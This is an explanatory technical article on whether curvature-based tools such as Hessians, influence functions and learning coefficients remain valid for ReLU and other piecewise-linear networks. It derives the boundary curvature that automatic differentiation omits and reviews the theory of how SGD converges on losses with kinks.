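# Are Hessian-based interpretability and influence methods valid on piecewise-linear (ReLU) networks?

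## What are curvature-based tools, and why might ReLU networks break them?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training changes those parameters to lower a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. Researchers use curvature-based tools to examine the shape of the loss around the parameters where training stopped. They use that shape to estimate which training examples mattered for a prediction, or how stable or complex the solution is.

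Most of the mathematics behind these tools assumes a smooth loss, but many networks do not have one. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), which dominated deep learning for years, has a corner at zero that carries over into the loss. Users of the tools do not always treat this as a restriction. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues, 2021) derives measures of influence, error bars and a warning of extrapolation from a single Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and presents all of these tools as independent of the model's architecture.

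### Gradients, Hessians and kinks

A ReLU unit computes ReLU(t) = max(0, t), where t, the unit's pre-activation, is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. When t is positive, the unit is on and outputs t; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Networks of such units are continuous and piecewise linear in their input. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) describes the linear regions as polyhedra, with nonlinearity only where they meet.

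Two units are enough to show this. Let f(x) = ReLU(x − a) − ReLU(x − b), where the thresholds a and b are the only parameters. With a = 1 and b = 3, the output is 0 up to x = 1, rises with slope 1 to 2 at x = 3, and is constant after that. The corners at 1 and 3 are kinks in f as a function of the input x.

If we now fix the input at one training example, x = 2, and vary the thresholds a and b, the first unit is on when a < 2 and the second when b < 2. The lines a = 2 and b = 2 therefore divide the parameter plane into four cells. Within a cell, no unit switches on or off for any example. A second example at x = 4 adds two more lines, for a total of nine cells, and n distinct examples give (n + 1)² cells.

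Suppose the loss is half the squared error, ½(f − y)², where y is the target. The gradient lists the slope of the loss in each parameter. The Hessian is the square table of second derivatives, which shows how each slope changes as each parameter moves. Where both units are on, f = b − a, and the Hessian has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along its eigenvectors. The curvature is 2 for moving the thresholds equally in opposite directions and 0 for shifting both equally in the same direction, which leaves the output unchanged.

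This description fails at a kink. If b = 3, the second unit is off. With y = 0.5, the slope of the loss with respect to a then rises to 0.5 as a approaches 2 from below. Above 2, the first unit is also off, so the output stays at 0 and the slope is 0. The second derivative with respect to a is 1 just below 2, 0 above it, and undefined at 2. Automatic differentiation, which software uses to compute derivatives, still returns a number at 2, but that number leaves out the jump in slope.

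### What the tools are for

An influence function uses gradients and the inverse of the Hessian to estimate how a trained model would change if one training example carried slightly more or less weight. The usual check is to retrain the model without that example and compare the actual change with the estimate, which is called leave-one-out retraining. The derivation needs a loss with two continuous derivatives and a minimum at which the Hessian is invertible. The second condition is doubtful for smooth networks too. Dawid and colleagues note that most eigenvalues of a trained network's Hessian are close to zero and a few are negative.

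The Hessian's eigenvalues, together called its spectrum, show how strongly the data constrain the parameters in each direction. The largest eigenvalue of the training loss's Hessian is called the sharpness. It limits how large a step gradient descent can take without diverging from a minimum, and many researchers suspect that flatter minima generalise better to new data. This reasoning approximates the loss near a point by a quadratic, which again requires two derivatives. Theorists still apply it to ReLU networks. For example, *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds on how well flat solutions generalise in two-layer ReLU networks.

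Learning coefficients come from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different parameters fit equally well. The coefficient is the exponent that describes how fast the volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks as the loss tolerance falls, and researchers interpret it as a measure of effective complexity. The standard theory assumes that the loss is analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series around every point. This is a stronger condition than having two derivatives, and it excludes any function with a corner.

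One can also keep the parameters fixed and differentiate twice with respect to the input. The resulting Hessian shows which pairs of input features, such as two pixels, jointly affect a prediction. For a ReLU network, this Hessian is exactly zero inside every linear region, unless a final softmax (which turns scores into probabilities) adds curvature.

### The case against curvature, and the replies

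A sceptic would argue that a ReLU network has no curvature to measure. The network is a large set of switches, and a small enough change flips none of them, so the output is locally linear. So is the loss, apart from the curvature that the loss function itself adds. The loss landscape is therefore made of flat facets, and a method that looks for subtle differential geometry there should reveal nothing about how the network behaves or trains. Two observations seem to support this argument. Networks with ReLU, sigmoid or GELU units (GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU) end up behaving much alike, which suggests that the extra smoothness makes little difference. Many components inside trained language models are also plainly either on or off.

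*A Combinatorial Perspective on the Optimization of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Matena and Raffel, 2022) gives a rigorous counterpart to the combinatorial part of the argument. It describes training such a network as a search over the on/off pattern of each training example, followed by a constrained convex problem once the patterns are fixed. The search makes the task NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. But the convex problem within each pattern is an ordinary optimisation problem, and curvature-based methods are suited to it.

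The claim that smoothness adds nothing is less well supported. In *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that networks with smooth activations and only six or seven layers can approximate targets of any degree of smoothness at the best possible rate just by growing wider, which ReLU networks of fixed depth cannot do. These theorems show that the choice of activation matters, but they settle little about the loss of a trained language model because they are about what a network could represent.

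Some evidence is also hard for sceptics to explain. Optimisers with momentum, which average recent gradients, make most sense on a locally smooth surface, and they work well on ReLU networks. Researchers have linked learning coefficients to changes in what networks do.

The Hessian that software returns for a ReLU network is usually far from zero, which answers the claim that there is nothing to compute. The loss can be curved even where the network's output is linear. In the two-unit network, the output is linear in the thresholds, but the Hessian of the squared error still has an eigenvalue of 2. In deeper networks, the weights of successive layers multiply one another, so the output is not jointly linear in the parameters even with every switch fixed. However, the computed Hessian describes only a single cell, so it may not be the curvature people wanted to measure.

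A more interesting reply is that averaging smooths out the kinks. The training loss is a mean over many examples, each with kinks in different places. With n examples, each jump in the gradient is about 1/n as large, and there are about n times as many jumps. Given unlimited data from a smooth distribution, the jumps merge into a continuous slope. The essay *On polytopes* makes a related case that statistics over many linear regions in the input are informative, even though single regions are nearly worthless. If sin x is drawn with straight segments between randomly chosen points, the length of any one segment is mostly noise, but the density of breakpoints over many segments carries information about the curve. We can expect a network to put more breakpoints where the function bends more.

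Averaging does not automatically fix the Hessian, as linear interpolation shows. When straight segments of width h approximate a smooth curve, their values have an error of order h² and their slopes an error of order h, but their second derivative is zero however small h is. Using smaller facets therefore improves the values and gradients but not the second derivative on a facet. Similarly, the slope of one tread of the staircase need not match the slope of the ramp.

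Even gradients are reliable only if they are roughly similar across neighbouring facets. The facets might instead resemble the zigzags of an unsmoothed training curve, where the slope of one tiny segment doesn't indicate the overall trend. Defenders of the smooth picture argue that large batches and momentum average over such variations, but this is a conjecture about trained networks that needs to be tested by measurement.

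The remaining reply is that, at scale, training presumably follows a blurred version of the exact landscape. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter language model with 28 feed-forward layers of 20,480 units each. Every token of training text (a word or part of a word) therefore adds 573,440 surfaces in parameter space on which some unit switches on or off. A step small enough to cross none of them would be useless for training. This is a decent defence of treating training as motion on a smooth surface, but a weaker defence of relying on a Hessian computed at one point, because the next step leaves the cell that the Hessian describes.

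### Which networks have kinks in 2026?

How far all this touches current practice depends on what exactly jumps at a boundary. Φ below is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Component | Rule | What jumps at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, t) | the first derivative |
| Clamp | t, held constant beyond a limit | the first derivative |
| Squared ReLU | max(0, t)² | the second derivative |
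| GELU | t · Φ(t) | nothing |
| SiLU, or swish | t / (1 + e^(−t)) | nothing |
| TopK selection, hard routing | keep the k highest-scoring items and drop the rest | in general, the output itself |

ReLU displaced the older sigmoid units because its gradients do not vanish, and it was used in AlexNet and ResNet, the image classifiers that shaped a decade of vision research. Large models have since returned to smooth functions. Liu and colleagues list the language models GPT, LLaMA and DeepSeek as examples, along with vision transformers and diffusion models. According to *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), most modern models use gated units, particularly SwiGLU, which multiplies one linear function of the layer's input by the SiLU of another. The feed-forward layers of a typical language model therefore have no kinks. Designers of new activations still try to beat SwiGLU.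 *PowLU* (2026) compares against it in models of up to 124 billion parameters, and *ParGLU* (2026) does so in models of up to 152 million.

However, how much a smooth activation helps depends partly on the scale of its inputs. GELU and SiLU stay within a fixed distance of ReLU, and nearly all of their curvature is within a few units of zero. If pre-activations run into the tens, SiLU behaves much like ReLU, and a quadratic approximation can fail almost as badly as it does at ReLU's corner.

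NVIDIA's Nemotron models are the main exception among the large open models considered here. The feed-forward layers of Nemotron Nano 2 use squared ReLU, and so do the expert layers in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) scale the Nano design up to 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, so the whole family probably uses squared ReLU. The smaller model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) starts from Nano's trained weights and almost certainly keeps Nano's activation function. Squared ReLU is a milder case than plain ReLU because the gradient has no jumps and a Hessian exists everywhere except exactly on the boundary, but the loss is still not analytic.

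Clamping also reintroduces kinks into SwiGLU models, one at each limit. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports clamping the linear part of SwiGLU to between −10 and 10 and capping the gate at 10, because extreme values were destabilising training. PowLU's baselines also include a clipped SwiGLU, so the practice is not limited to one laboratory.

Hard routing is far more common and violates smoothness more severely than ReLU. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) ranks leading models by human preference as of June 2026, and 11 of the 13 open-weight models in its table are mixtures of experts. When a tiny change in parameters swaps one expert for another, the loss can jump because the two experts generally compute different functions.

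DeepSeek-V4 picks 6 of 256 or 384 routed experts for each token. Some of its attention layers also score compressed blocks of earlier text, using a ReLU in the scoring, and keep only the top 512 or 1,024. In the first three expert layers, a fixed function of the token's identity chooses the experts, so changing the parameters cannot cause a jump by switching experts. DeepSeek's engineers also found that routing seemed to aggravate the outliers behind sudden spikes in the loss, and that choosing experts with slightly older parameters helped. They offer no full explanation, so this is at most a hint that the jumps matter in training.

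Fewer networks are strictly piecewise linear. A transformer with ReLU units is not, because attention and normalisation are curved operations. ResNet-style classifiers are piecewise linear up to their final softmax, as are the small fully connected networks on which much of the theory rests. Sparse autoencoders with ReLU units are also piecewise linear. Interpretability researchers train these small networks to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features. Some versions instead use TopK units, which keep the k largest values and set the rest to zero, so their output can jump. These kinks and jumps affect a Hessian of the autoencoder's own training loss even when every activation function in the language model is smooth.

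## What does the Hessian of a ReLU network contain, and what does it leave out?

Within a cell, the Hessian of a ReLU network's loss has two parts, and automatic differentiation computes both. The Hessian leaves out the changes in the loss's slope at the borders between cells, and collecting more data does not make this omission smaller.

### The Hessian inside a cell

Let f be the network's output on one example and ℓ(f) the loss. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss in the parameters is r∇f. Here ∇f lists the derivatives of the output, and r, the residual, is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For half the squared error, the residual is the prediction minus the target. Differentiating again gives

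Hessian = ℓ″(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ + r ∇²f

The term ℓ″(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ is the Gauss–Newton matrix. It would be the whole Hessian if the output were linear in the parameters. For a convex loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy, ℓ″ is never negative, so the Gauss–Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The other term is the residual times the output's second derivatives, ∇²f, so it is zero on any example that the network fits exactly.

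For a classifier with several outputs, ℓ″ is a matrix. With softmax probabilities p and cross-entropy loss, this matrix is diag(p) − ppᵀ, and each output's residual is its probability, minus 1 for the correct class.

An example with one hidden unit shows that the residual term can matter. Take f = v · ReLU(wx) with x = 1, w = v = 1 and a target of 3. The output is then 1 and the residual is −2. The Gauss–Newton matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), so its curvature is 2 for raising both weights together and 0 for raising one while lowering the other. While the unit is on, f = vw, and its only non-zero second derivative is the mixed one, which is 1. The residual term therefore has rows (0, −2) and (−2, 0), and the full Hessian has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its curvature is 0 for raising both weights together and 2 for moving them in opposite directions, the reverse of the Gauss–Newton result.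 If the target were 1, the residual would be zero and the two matrices would be equal.

### Linear in the input, but not in the parameters

With the on/off pattern fixed, the output of a ReLU network without biases is a plain product of matrices:

f(x) = W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) … D_1 W_1 x

W_1 to W_L are the layers' weight matrices, and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. For fixed weights, this expression is linear in x. Each weight matrix appears only once, so for a fixed x the output is also linear in any one layer's weights while the others stay fixed. Such a function is called multilinear. Biases add constants within each layer and do not change this conclusion.

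Multiplying out the product gives a sum over active paths from input to output, meaning paths whose units are all on. Each active path contributes its input value times all the weights along it. A path uses only one weight from each layer, so the second derivative in any single weight is zero, as is the mixed second derivative for two weights in the same layer. For two weights in different layers, the mixed derivative is the sum over active paths through both, with those two weights left out of each path's product, and it is generally not zero.

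Every diagonal entry of ∇²f is therefore zero within a cell. This makes the eigenvalues of the residual term sum to zero, so the term has both positive and negative eigenvalues unless it is zero. With a convex loss function, the Gauss–Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so any that software reports for a ReLU network must come from the residual term. The two-unit network in the previous section had no residual term because its only parameters were thresholds in a single layer, so its Hessian was equal to the Gauss–Newton matrix.

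Convolutional layers fit the same description because they are linear in their filters. Networks that reuse weights across layers do not fit it, since a weight can then multiply itself. Normalisation and attention also add curvature.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear in its input but generally not in its parameters, so ∇²f, its second derivative with respect to the parameters, is not generally zero. Assuming that it is zero almost everywhere is a common mistake, and *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino et al., 2025) makes it in a proof. The paper studies task arithmetic, which merges models by subtracting the original weights from each fine-tuned copy and adding the resulting differences back to the original. It bounds how far the merged model can drift from joint training on all the tasks. The bound depends on the Hessian, and for ReLU networks the proof drops ∇²f and keeps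 only the Gauss–Newton matrix.

A ReLU network's output can have a nonzero second derivative with respect to its weights even where no unit switches on or off. If we multiply every weight in a bias-free network with L layers by a positive number s, every pre-activation keeps its sign, so no unit switches, and the output f grows by a factor of s to the power L. The second derivative with respect to s at s = 1 is therefore L(L − 1)f. For a three-layer network, this is 6f, which is nonzero whenever the output is nonzero.

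The ReLU bound of Zhou and colleagues therefore covers only part of the Hessian, and not always the larger part. In the one-unit example, the Gauss–Newton matrix shrinks with the square of the weights, while the mixed term stays at r times x however small the weights are. Their main observation is that, after one epoch of full-batch gradient descent, adding task vectors gives exactly the same weights as one step of joint training. That argument uses no second derivatives, so it does not depend on the bound.

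### The curvature at the kinks

In *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning*, a study of the fluctuations in stochastic gradient training, Itin (2026) distinguishes two matrices that are equal for smooth activations but differ for ReLU. The regular Hessian is the second derivative of the loss with the on/off pattern held fixed, as it has been so far, averaged over the data. The population Hessian is the second derivative of the loss after it has been averaged over the data distribution, where that derivative exists. The population Hessian minus the regular Hessian is the boundary curvature, which Itin calls singular curvature.

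The order of differentiating and averaging matters because the chosen parameters almost never lie exactly on any example's kink, so differentiating first misses every kink. Averaging first merges the jumps in slope at the kinks into a continuous slope, as the previous section described, and the derivative of that slope includes their contribution.

We can consider a single parameter θ and one hidden unit, with pre-activation z and outgoing weight v, to find how much the kinks add. Let ż be the rate at which z changes with θ, and let p(0) be the density of pre-activations at zero across the data. Suppose θ increases by a small amount h.

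1. Each pre-activation moves by żh, so the unit switches on a share p(0)|ż|h of the examples.
2. While the unit is on, its contribution to the slope of an example's loss is r · v · ż. While it is off, the contribution is zero.
3. If ż is positive, the unit switches on and the slope gains r · v · ż. If ż is negative, the unit switches off and the slope loses r · v · ż, which is the same as gaining r · v · |ż|.
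4. The average slope therefore changes by r · v · p(0) · ż² · h. Dividing by h gives the curvature.

The result, with r and ż² averaged over the examples that sit on the kink, is

boundary curvature = residual × outgoing weight × density at the kink × (rate of change of the pre-activation)²

With many parameters, the squared rate becomes the matrix ∇z ∇zᵀ, and the contributions of all units add up. In a deeper network, the derivative of the output with respect to the unit's activation replaces the outgoing weight. The product of the residual and this derivative is the signal that backpropagation already computes for each unit. For a leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope when off, the formula must also be multiplied by the size of the jump in slope.

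The sign depends only on the residual and the outgoing weight. The slope of the loss jumps up at the kink, making it convex, if their product is positive, and jumps down, making it concave, if the product is negative. A unit with a positive outgoing weight can only raise the output by switching on. This adds to the error and bends the loss upward if the output is already too high, but reduces the error and bends the loss downward if the output is too low. In the two-unit network of the previous section, the residual at the kink a = 2 is −0.5 and the outgoing weight is 1, so the rule correctly predicts the drop in slope from 0.5 to 0.

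The boundary curvature depends on the average residual of the examples on the kink and vanishes wherever that average is zero. Label noise with zero mean therefore cancels out, and errors elsewhere in the input space have no effect. A network that has learned the true function everywhere has no boundary curvature, even though its output still has kinks.

| Part of the curvature | Formula | Returned by automatic differentiation? | When it vanishes |
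|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton matrix | ℓ″ ∇f ∇fᵀ | yes | the output doesn't respond to the parameters |
| Residual term | r ∇²f, pattern fixed | yes | zero residual, or only one layer is trained |
| Boundary curvature | r · v · p(0) · ∇z ∇zᵀ | no | zero residual at the kink, no data near it, or an activation whose slope does not jump |

In a two-layer network, the boundary curvature contributes to Hessian entries where the residual term is zero. These entries pair a unit's incoming weights with one another, whereas the residual term pairs incoming weights with outgoing ones. In deeper networks, a late unit's pre-activation depends on every earlier layer, so its boundary curvature also involves the weights of those layers.

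The formula also applies to the newer components from the previous section. Squared ReLU has no boundary curvature because its slope does not jump. The clamps in DeepSeek-V4 do have boundary curvature, and at an upper limit the sign rule reverses because the clamp's slope drops there instead of rising. When hard routing or TopK selection makes the loss itself jump, the averaged gradient already lacks a boundary term, whereas with ReLU the omission first appears in the Hessian.

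### An example with one threshold

The following example is an original calculation, not a published result. Let f(x) = ReLU(x − θ), with x spread uniformly between −1 and 1, a constant target of 0.25, and half the squared error as the loss. For thresholds between −1 and 1, the slope of the average loss is

L′(θ) = 1/64 − ¼(0.75 − θ)²

The minimum is at θ = 0.5. Differentiating L′ gives ½(0.75 − θ), so the population Hessian at the minimum is 0.125.

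Automatic differentiation computes only the regular Hessian, which is 0.25, twice the true curvature of the average loss. The quarter of examples above the threshold of 0.5 each contribute a curvature of 1, and the rest contribute 0. The boundary formula accounts for the difference. At x = 0.5, the output is 0, the residual is −0.25, the outgoing weight is 1, the density is ½ and the squared rate of change is 1, so the boundary curvature is −0.125.

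With 1,000 random examples instead of a continuous distribution, the slope has a sawtooth shape. It rises at a rate of about 0.25 between examples and drops by 0.00025 each time the threshold passes an example near 0.5. There are about 500 examples per unit of θ, so the drops remove 0.125 per unit, half of the rise. Measuring the slope at 0.4 and 0.6 and dividing the difference by 0.2 gives 0.125, give or take about 0.016 from sampling. With more data, this measurement gets closer to 0.125, while the Hessian from automatic differentiation converges to 0.25.

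The error also affects any method that uses the inverse of the Hessian. If the target changes from 0.25 to a nearby value y, the exact minimum moves to θ = 1 − 2y, so the threshold moves by −2 per unit of change in the target. The standard approximation divides the change in slope, 0.25 per unit of target, by the Hessian and flips the sign. This gives the correct value of −2 with the population Hessian, but only −1, half the real movement, with the regular Hessian.

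The boundary curvature changes sign if the target is instead the line 2x − 1. The loss then has a minimum at θ = 1/3, where the target is −1/3 and the residual at the kink is therefore +1/3. The regular Hessian is 1/3 and the boundary curvature is +1/6, for a total of 1/2. The regular Hessian can therefore be too low as well as too high, so no universal correction factor exists.

### When the missing part changes the sign

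For inputs that follow a standard normal distribution, Itin derives the boundary curvature of a whole two-layer network in closed form. The network is a committee of ReLU units whose incoming weight vectors are rescaled to length one before use. A second, fixed committee, called the teacher, supplies the targets, and the network being trained is the student. Student unit j has direction n_j, original weight length s_j and outgoing weight o_j. Teacher unit l has direction t_l and outgoing weight c_l. The block of boundary curvature for the incoming weights of unit j is

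o_j / (2π s_j²) × [ Σ_(i≠j) o_i F_j(n_i) − Σ_l c_l F_j(t_l) ]

F_j(u) = sin φ · P_j + (P_j u)(P_j u)ᵀ / sin φ

Here φ is the angle between n_j and u, and P_j is the projection that removes the component along n_j. The blocks that link different units are zero because whether a unit is active depends only on its own incoming weights.

This is the general formula with the averages worked out. The square bracket is the residual on the plane where unit j switches. The other student units raise the output there, and the teacher units raise the target. Unit j adds nothing because it outputs zero on that plane. The two sums enter the residual with opposite signs, so a committee's boundary curvature has no fixed sign. They cancel when the student matches the teacher exactly.

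Itin checked the formula on committees of one, three and four units, with unequal weight lengths and outgoing weights of both signs. He subtracted a simulated regular Hessian, averaged over 4 million random inputs, from a population Hessian computed from a known formula. On entries of size 0.47 to 0.78, the difference matched the formula to within 0.004, the error expected from the simulation. The eigenvalues of the boundary curvature ranged from −0.95 to +0.07. In another test, along a training run with stochastic gradients, the boundary curvature in the direction of each step averaged −2.127% of the regular curvature, compared with −2.131% from the formula. The algebra is therefore well supported. The effect is large when the student's residuals are large, and small in a run that stays near a good fit.

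Automatic differentiation can give the wrong sign for the curvature of the population loss. This happens with a single student unit and a single teacher unit at right angles, when all lengths and outgoing weights are one. In the direction that rotates the student toward the teacher, Itin's formula gives a boundary curvature of −1/π, or about −0.318. The regular curvature, which is the part automatic differentiation computes, is +0.159, so the population curvature is −0.159.

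The same reversal determines how units specialise in a slightly larger model. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) analyse two student units that learn from two teacher units at an angle of at most 90 degrees, with normally distributed inputs and all outgoing weights fixed at one. They prove that every critical point with both student weights non-zero is either a global minimum or a saddle, and that the population Hessian has a direction of strictly negative curvature at each saddle. When the student weights start small, both students first approach the line halfway between the teachers, near one of these saddles, and then separate.

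This model trains only one layer, so the residual term of the regular Hessian is zero. That leaves the Gauss–Newton matrix, which cannot have a negative eigenvalue, so all the negative curvature at these saddles must be boundary curvature. One example is the saddle, for teachers at right angles, where both students have the same weight vector. While no unit switches, the output depends only on the sum of the two vectors. Moving them apart by equal amounts in opposite directions therefore changes nothing, and automatic differentiation gives a curvature of exactly zero. The population curvature in that direction is about −0.60. The Hessian computed inside a cell omits the push in the averaged gradient that separates the units.

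*Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models* (Arjevani and Field, 2020) derives the population eigenvalues for a similar model with k hidden units, k inputs and perpendicular teacher units, where again only the incoming weights are trained. At the global minimum the residual is zero everywhere, so the population Hessian equals the Gauss–Newton matrix. When k is large, all but a small share of its k² eigenvalues are about 0.091 or 0.409. At one family of poor local minima, where the loss stays well above zero, both values are lower by roughly 1/(π√k). Automatic differentiation at such a minimum would give the Gauss–Newton matrix, and any difference from these formulas beyond sampling error would be boundary curvature.

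### Why a smooth activation restores the missing term

One remedy is to replace ReLU with a smooth approximation such as softplus, τ log(1 + e^(t/τ)), which approaches ReLU as its width τ shrinks. On average, softplus avoids ReLU's problem however small τ is, even though the second derivative of a very narrow softplus is almost zero nearly everywhere.

The slope of softplus rises from 0 to 1, as ReLU's does, but gradually. Its second derivative is a bump centred on zero, with height 1/(4τ) and area exactly 1. Halving the bump's width halves the number of examples under it and doubles what each contributes, so the average over the data stays close to p(0), the density in the boundary formula. For ReLU, all of the area is at a single point, and automatic differentiation leaves it out.

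Itin makes this precise in a lemma about finite steps. Let φ be the activation function, z a pre-activation and δ its change during a step, and let p be the density of z given δ. The expected error of the linear approximation φ(z) + δφ′(z) is

(δ²/2) ∫ p φ″ dz − (δ³/6) ∫ p′ φ″ dz + terms of order δ⁴

The result requires p to be twice continuously differentiable, with p and its derivatives bounded and integrable. For ReLU, the first integral equals p(0), but a quadratic model built from automatic differentiation omits this term, so it misses (δ²/2)p(0) on average. For softplus, the quadratic model includes the whole δ² term on average, and the remaining expected error is at most |δ|³/6 times the steepest slope of p, whatever the width.

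This holds even when the step is much longer than τ. The quadratic approximation may then be very inaccurate for an individual example, because most examples that switch during the step start outside the bump and show no curvature, while the few that start under it show far too much. These errors offset each other across the data.

Halving the step distinguishes ReLU from a smooth activation. For ReLU, the missing term and the quadratic term both fall to a quarter of their size, so the relative error stays the same. For a smooth activation, the relative error roughly halves. Itin saw both patterns in small image classifiers.

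This holds only on average, and a finite dataset may put very few examples under a narrow bump. Estimating p(0) from n examples with softplus's second derivative gives a relative standard error of about √(1/(6τ · n · p(0))). With 1,000 examples and a density of 0.5, that is 18% for τ = 0.01 but 183% for τ = 0.0001, where the estimate is usually near zero and occasionally far too large. A narrow softplus on a small dataset therefore usually behaves like ReLU, so the bump has to be wide enough to cover many examples.

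Itin points out that a small enough step on a fixed, finite batch crosses no kinks, and that at a typical point the ordinary Hessian of the finite loss equals the regular Hessian. Automatic differentiation therefore computes this Hessian correctly, but most uses of the Hessian concern steps that cross many kinks.

### An estimator that fails without the term

A simulation in *Precise Gradient Descent Training Dynamics for Finite-Width Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Han and Imaizumi, 2025) shows what can happen when a method uses the second derivative that software returns for ReLU. Han and Imaizumi derive an exact statistical description of gradient descent for networks of finite width. They use it to build an algorithm that estimates the error on new data at every training step, without a held-out test set. The algorithm corrects the network's pre-activations on the training data to account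 for the network having already trained on those examples. The correction depends on how each example's gradient signal responds to a change in the pre-activation. This response is calculated partly from the backpropagated signal multiplied by the activation's second derivative, the same product that produces boundary curvature.

Han and Imaizumi ran the algorithm on two-layer networks with 300 training examples, 600 input features and no label noise, for 50 steps and 120 repetitions. With ReLU and its second derivative set to zero, the estimates fluctuated widely, and their average drifted further from the true error as training went on. They compared this with a smoothed ReLU that follows t²/2 between 0 and 1 and a straight line of slope 1 after that. Its second derivative still jumps, since it is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 elsewhere, but the area under it is 1, and ordinary examples produce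 inputs to the activation in that interval. With this activation the estimates appeared to remain valid, although the formal theorem requires more smoothness. Han and Imaizumi conclude that setting ReLU's second derivative to zero is invalid and that the algorithm needs further corrections for ReLU.

The comparison changes both the network and the estimator, so it does not completely isolate the effect of the missing term. A cleaner test would keep the ReLU network and add an estimate of the boundary term to the algorithm. Still, the failure fits the theory well, as do the conditions that Han and Imaizumi conjecture to be sufficient. They expect their description of the training dynamics, which uses only gradients, to require only that the activation have a bounded slope, as ReLU does. They expect the error estimator, which uses second derivatives, to require that the slope change at a bounded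 rate, which ReLU's does not.

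## What do stochastic gradients follow on a loss with kinks, and where do they stop?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient on a small random batch of examples, takes a short step downhill, and repeats. On a ReLU network the gradient jumps at every kink, and the number that software returns exactly at a kink may not be a slope of the loss in any usual sense. Theorems explain why training works anyway, but they don't extend to the Hessian, because adding up the computed Hessian along a path does not recover the change in the gradient.

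### What software returns at a kink

The Clarke subdifferential is the standard substitute for a gradient at a kink. It contains every limit of gradients taken at nearby points where the gradient exists, and all weighted averages of those limits. ReLU has slope 0 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right, so its Clarke subdifferential at zero is the whole interval from 0 to 1. A point is Clarke critical if its Clarke subdifferential contains zero. Every local minimum is Clarke critical, but so is every local maximum. For example, −|t| is Clarke critical at zero, where it reaches its maximum.

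Automatic differentiation does not reliably return an element of this set. Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*, demonstrate this in TensorFlow with two programs for the same function, ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t) + t. At t = 0, TensorFlow returns a derivative of 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Subtracting the first from the second gives a function that is zero everywhere but has a reported derivative of 1 at t = 0. Subtracting that function from t leaves t, but the reported derivative at t = 0 is now 0. An optimiser that starts there would not move, even though the true slope is 1. Bolte and Pauwels call such a point an artificial critical point. The same construction can produce any derivative at any chosen point.

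These programs are contrived, but ordinary networks also evaluate ReLU at exactly zero. *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning* (Bolte and Pauwels, 2020) reports an experiment on bias-free networks with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, in which this happens with substantial probability for some architectures. It happens when every unit in one layer is off, because without biases every pre-activation in the next layer is then exactly zero. With two units per layer, each layer has a 1 in 4 chance of being entirely off, so a ten-layer network has about a 92% chance of passing exact zeros to a later layer. With ten units per layer, the chance is about 0.9%. The computed gradient is still correct in this case, since nothing passes through the layer that is off. But the textbook proof of the chain rule doesn't apply, because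 it requires every intermediate function to be differentiable where the program evaluates it, and ReLU is not differentiable at zero.

### Gradients that add up to the loss

Bolte and Pauwels get around the problem by asking for less at each point and more along paths. A conservative field D assigns a set of vectors to each parameter vector θ. Along any path θ(t), one may pick any vector v(t) from the set at each point, and the following must hold:

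L(end) − L(start) = ∫ v(t) · θ′(t) dt

Equivalently, the integral around every closed loop is zero. (The sets must also be non-empty, closed and bounded, and must contain the limits of vectors chosen at nearby points.)

A wrong value at an isolated point can't affect an integral. The harder case is a path that runs along a kink for a while. Suppose L = |u| with two parameters, u and v, and the path follows the line u = 0. The Clarke subdifferential there contains the vectors (s, 0) for every s between −1 and 1. These vectors differ only in the u component, which points away from the kink. The path moves in the direction (0, 1), so its dot product with each of them is zero, which is correct because the loss does not change along the path.

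A conservative field equals the ordinary gradient almost everywhere, and the Clarke subdifferential is the smallest such field with convex values. Conservative fields are useful because their sums and compositions are also conservative. The Clarke subdifferential lacks this property because adding the Clarke sets of two functions can give a larger set than the Clarke set of their sum, which is how artificial critical points arise. Backpropagation consists only of sums and compositions, so Bolte and Pauwels can prove that it always returns an element of a conservative field for the loss.

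The proof requires activation and loss functions that are continuous, have bounded slopes on bounded regions, and belong to a class that excludes infinitely many oscillations in a bounded region. ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid, softplus and squared error all meet these conditions. Hard routing and TopK selection generally don't, because they can make the loss itself jump.

### Where SGD converges

With this result, SGD on a ReLU network becomes a noisy version of a flow along which the loss cannot rise. Bolte and Pauwels prove that every point SGD keeps returning to is critical for the backpropagation field, and that the loss has the same value at all of these points. They assume that the parameters stay bounded and that the batches are drawn independently. The step sizes must shrink faster than 1/log k, where k counts the steps, but still add up to infinity, since otherwise training could halt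 anywhere. A schedule proportional to 1/√k satisfies both step-size conditions, but a constant step size fails the first. The common practice of shuffling the data and working through it breaks the independence assumption, because each batch depends on the earlier ones.

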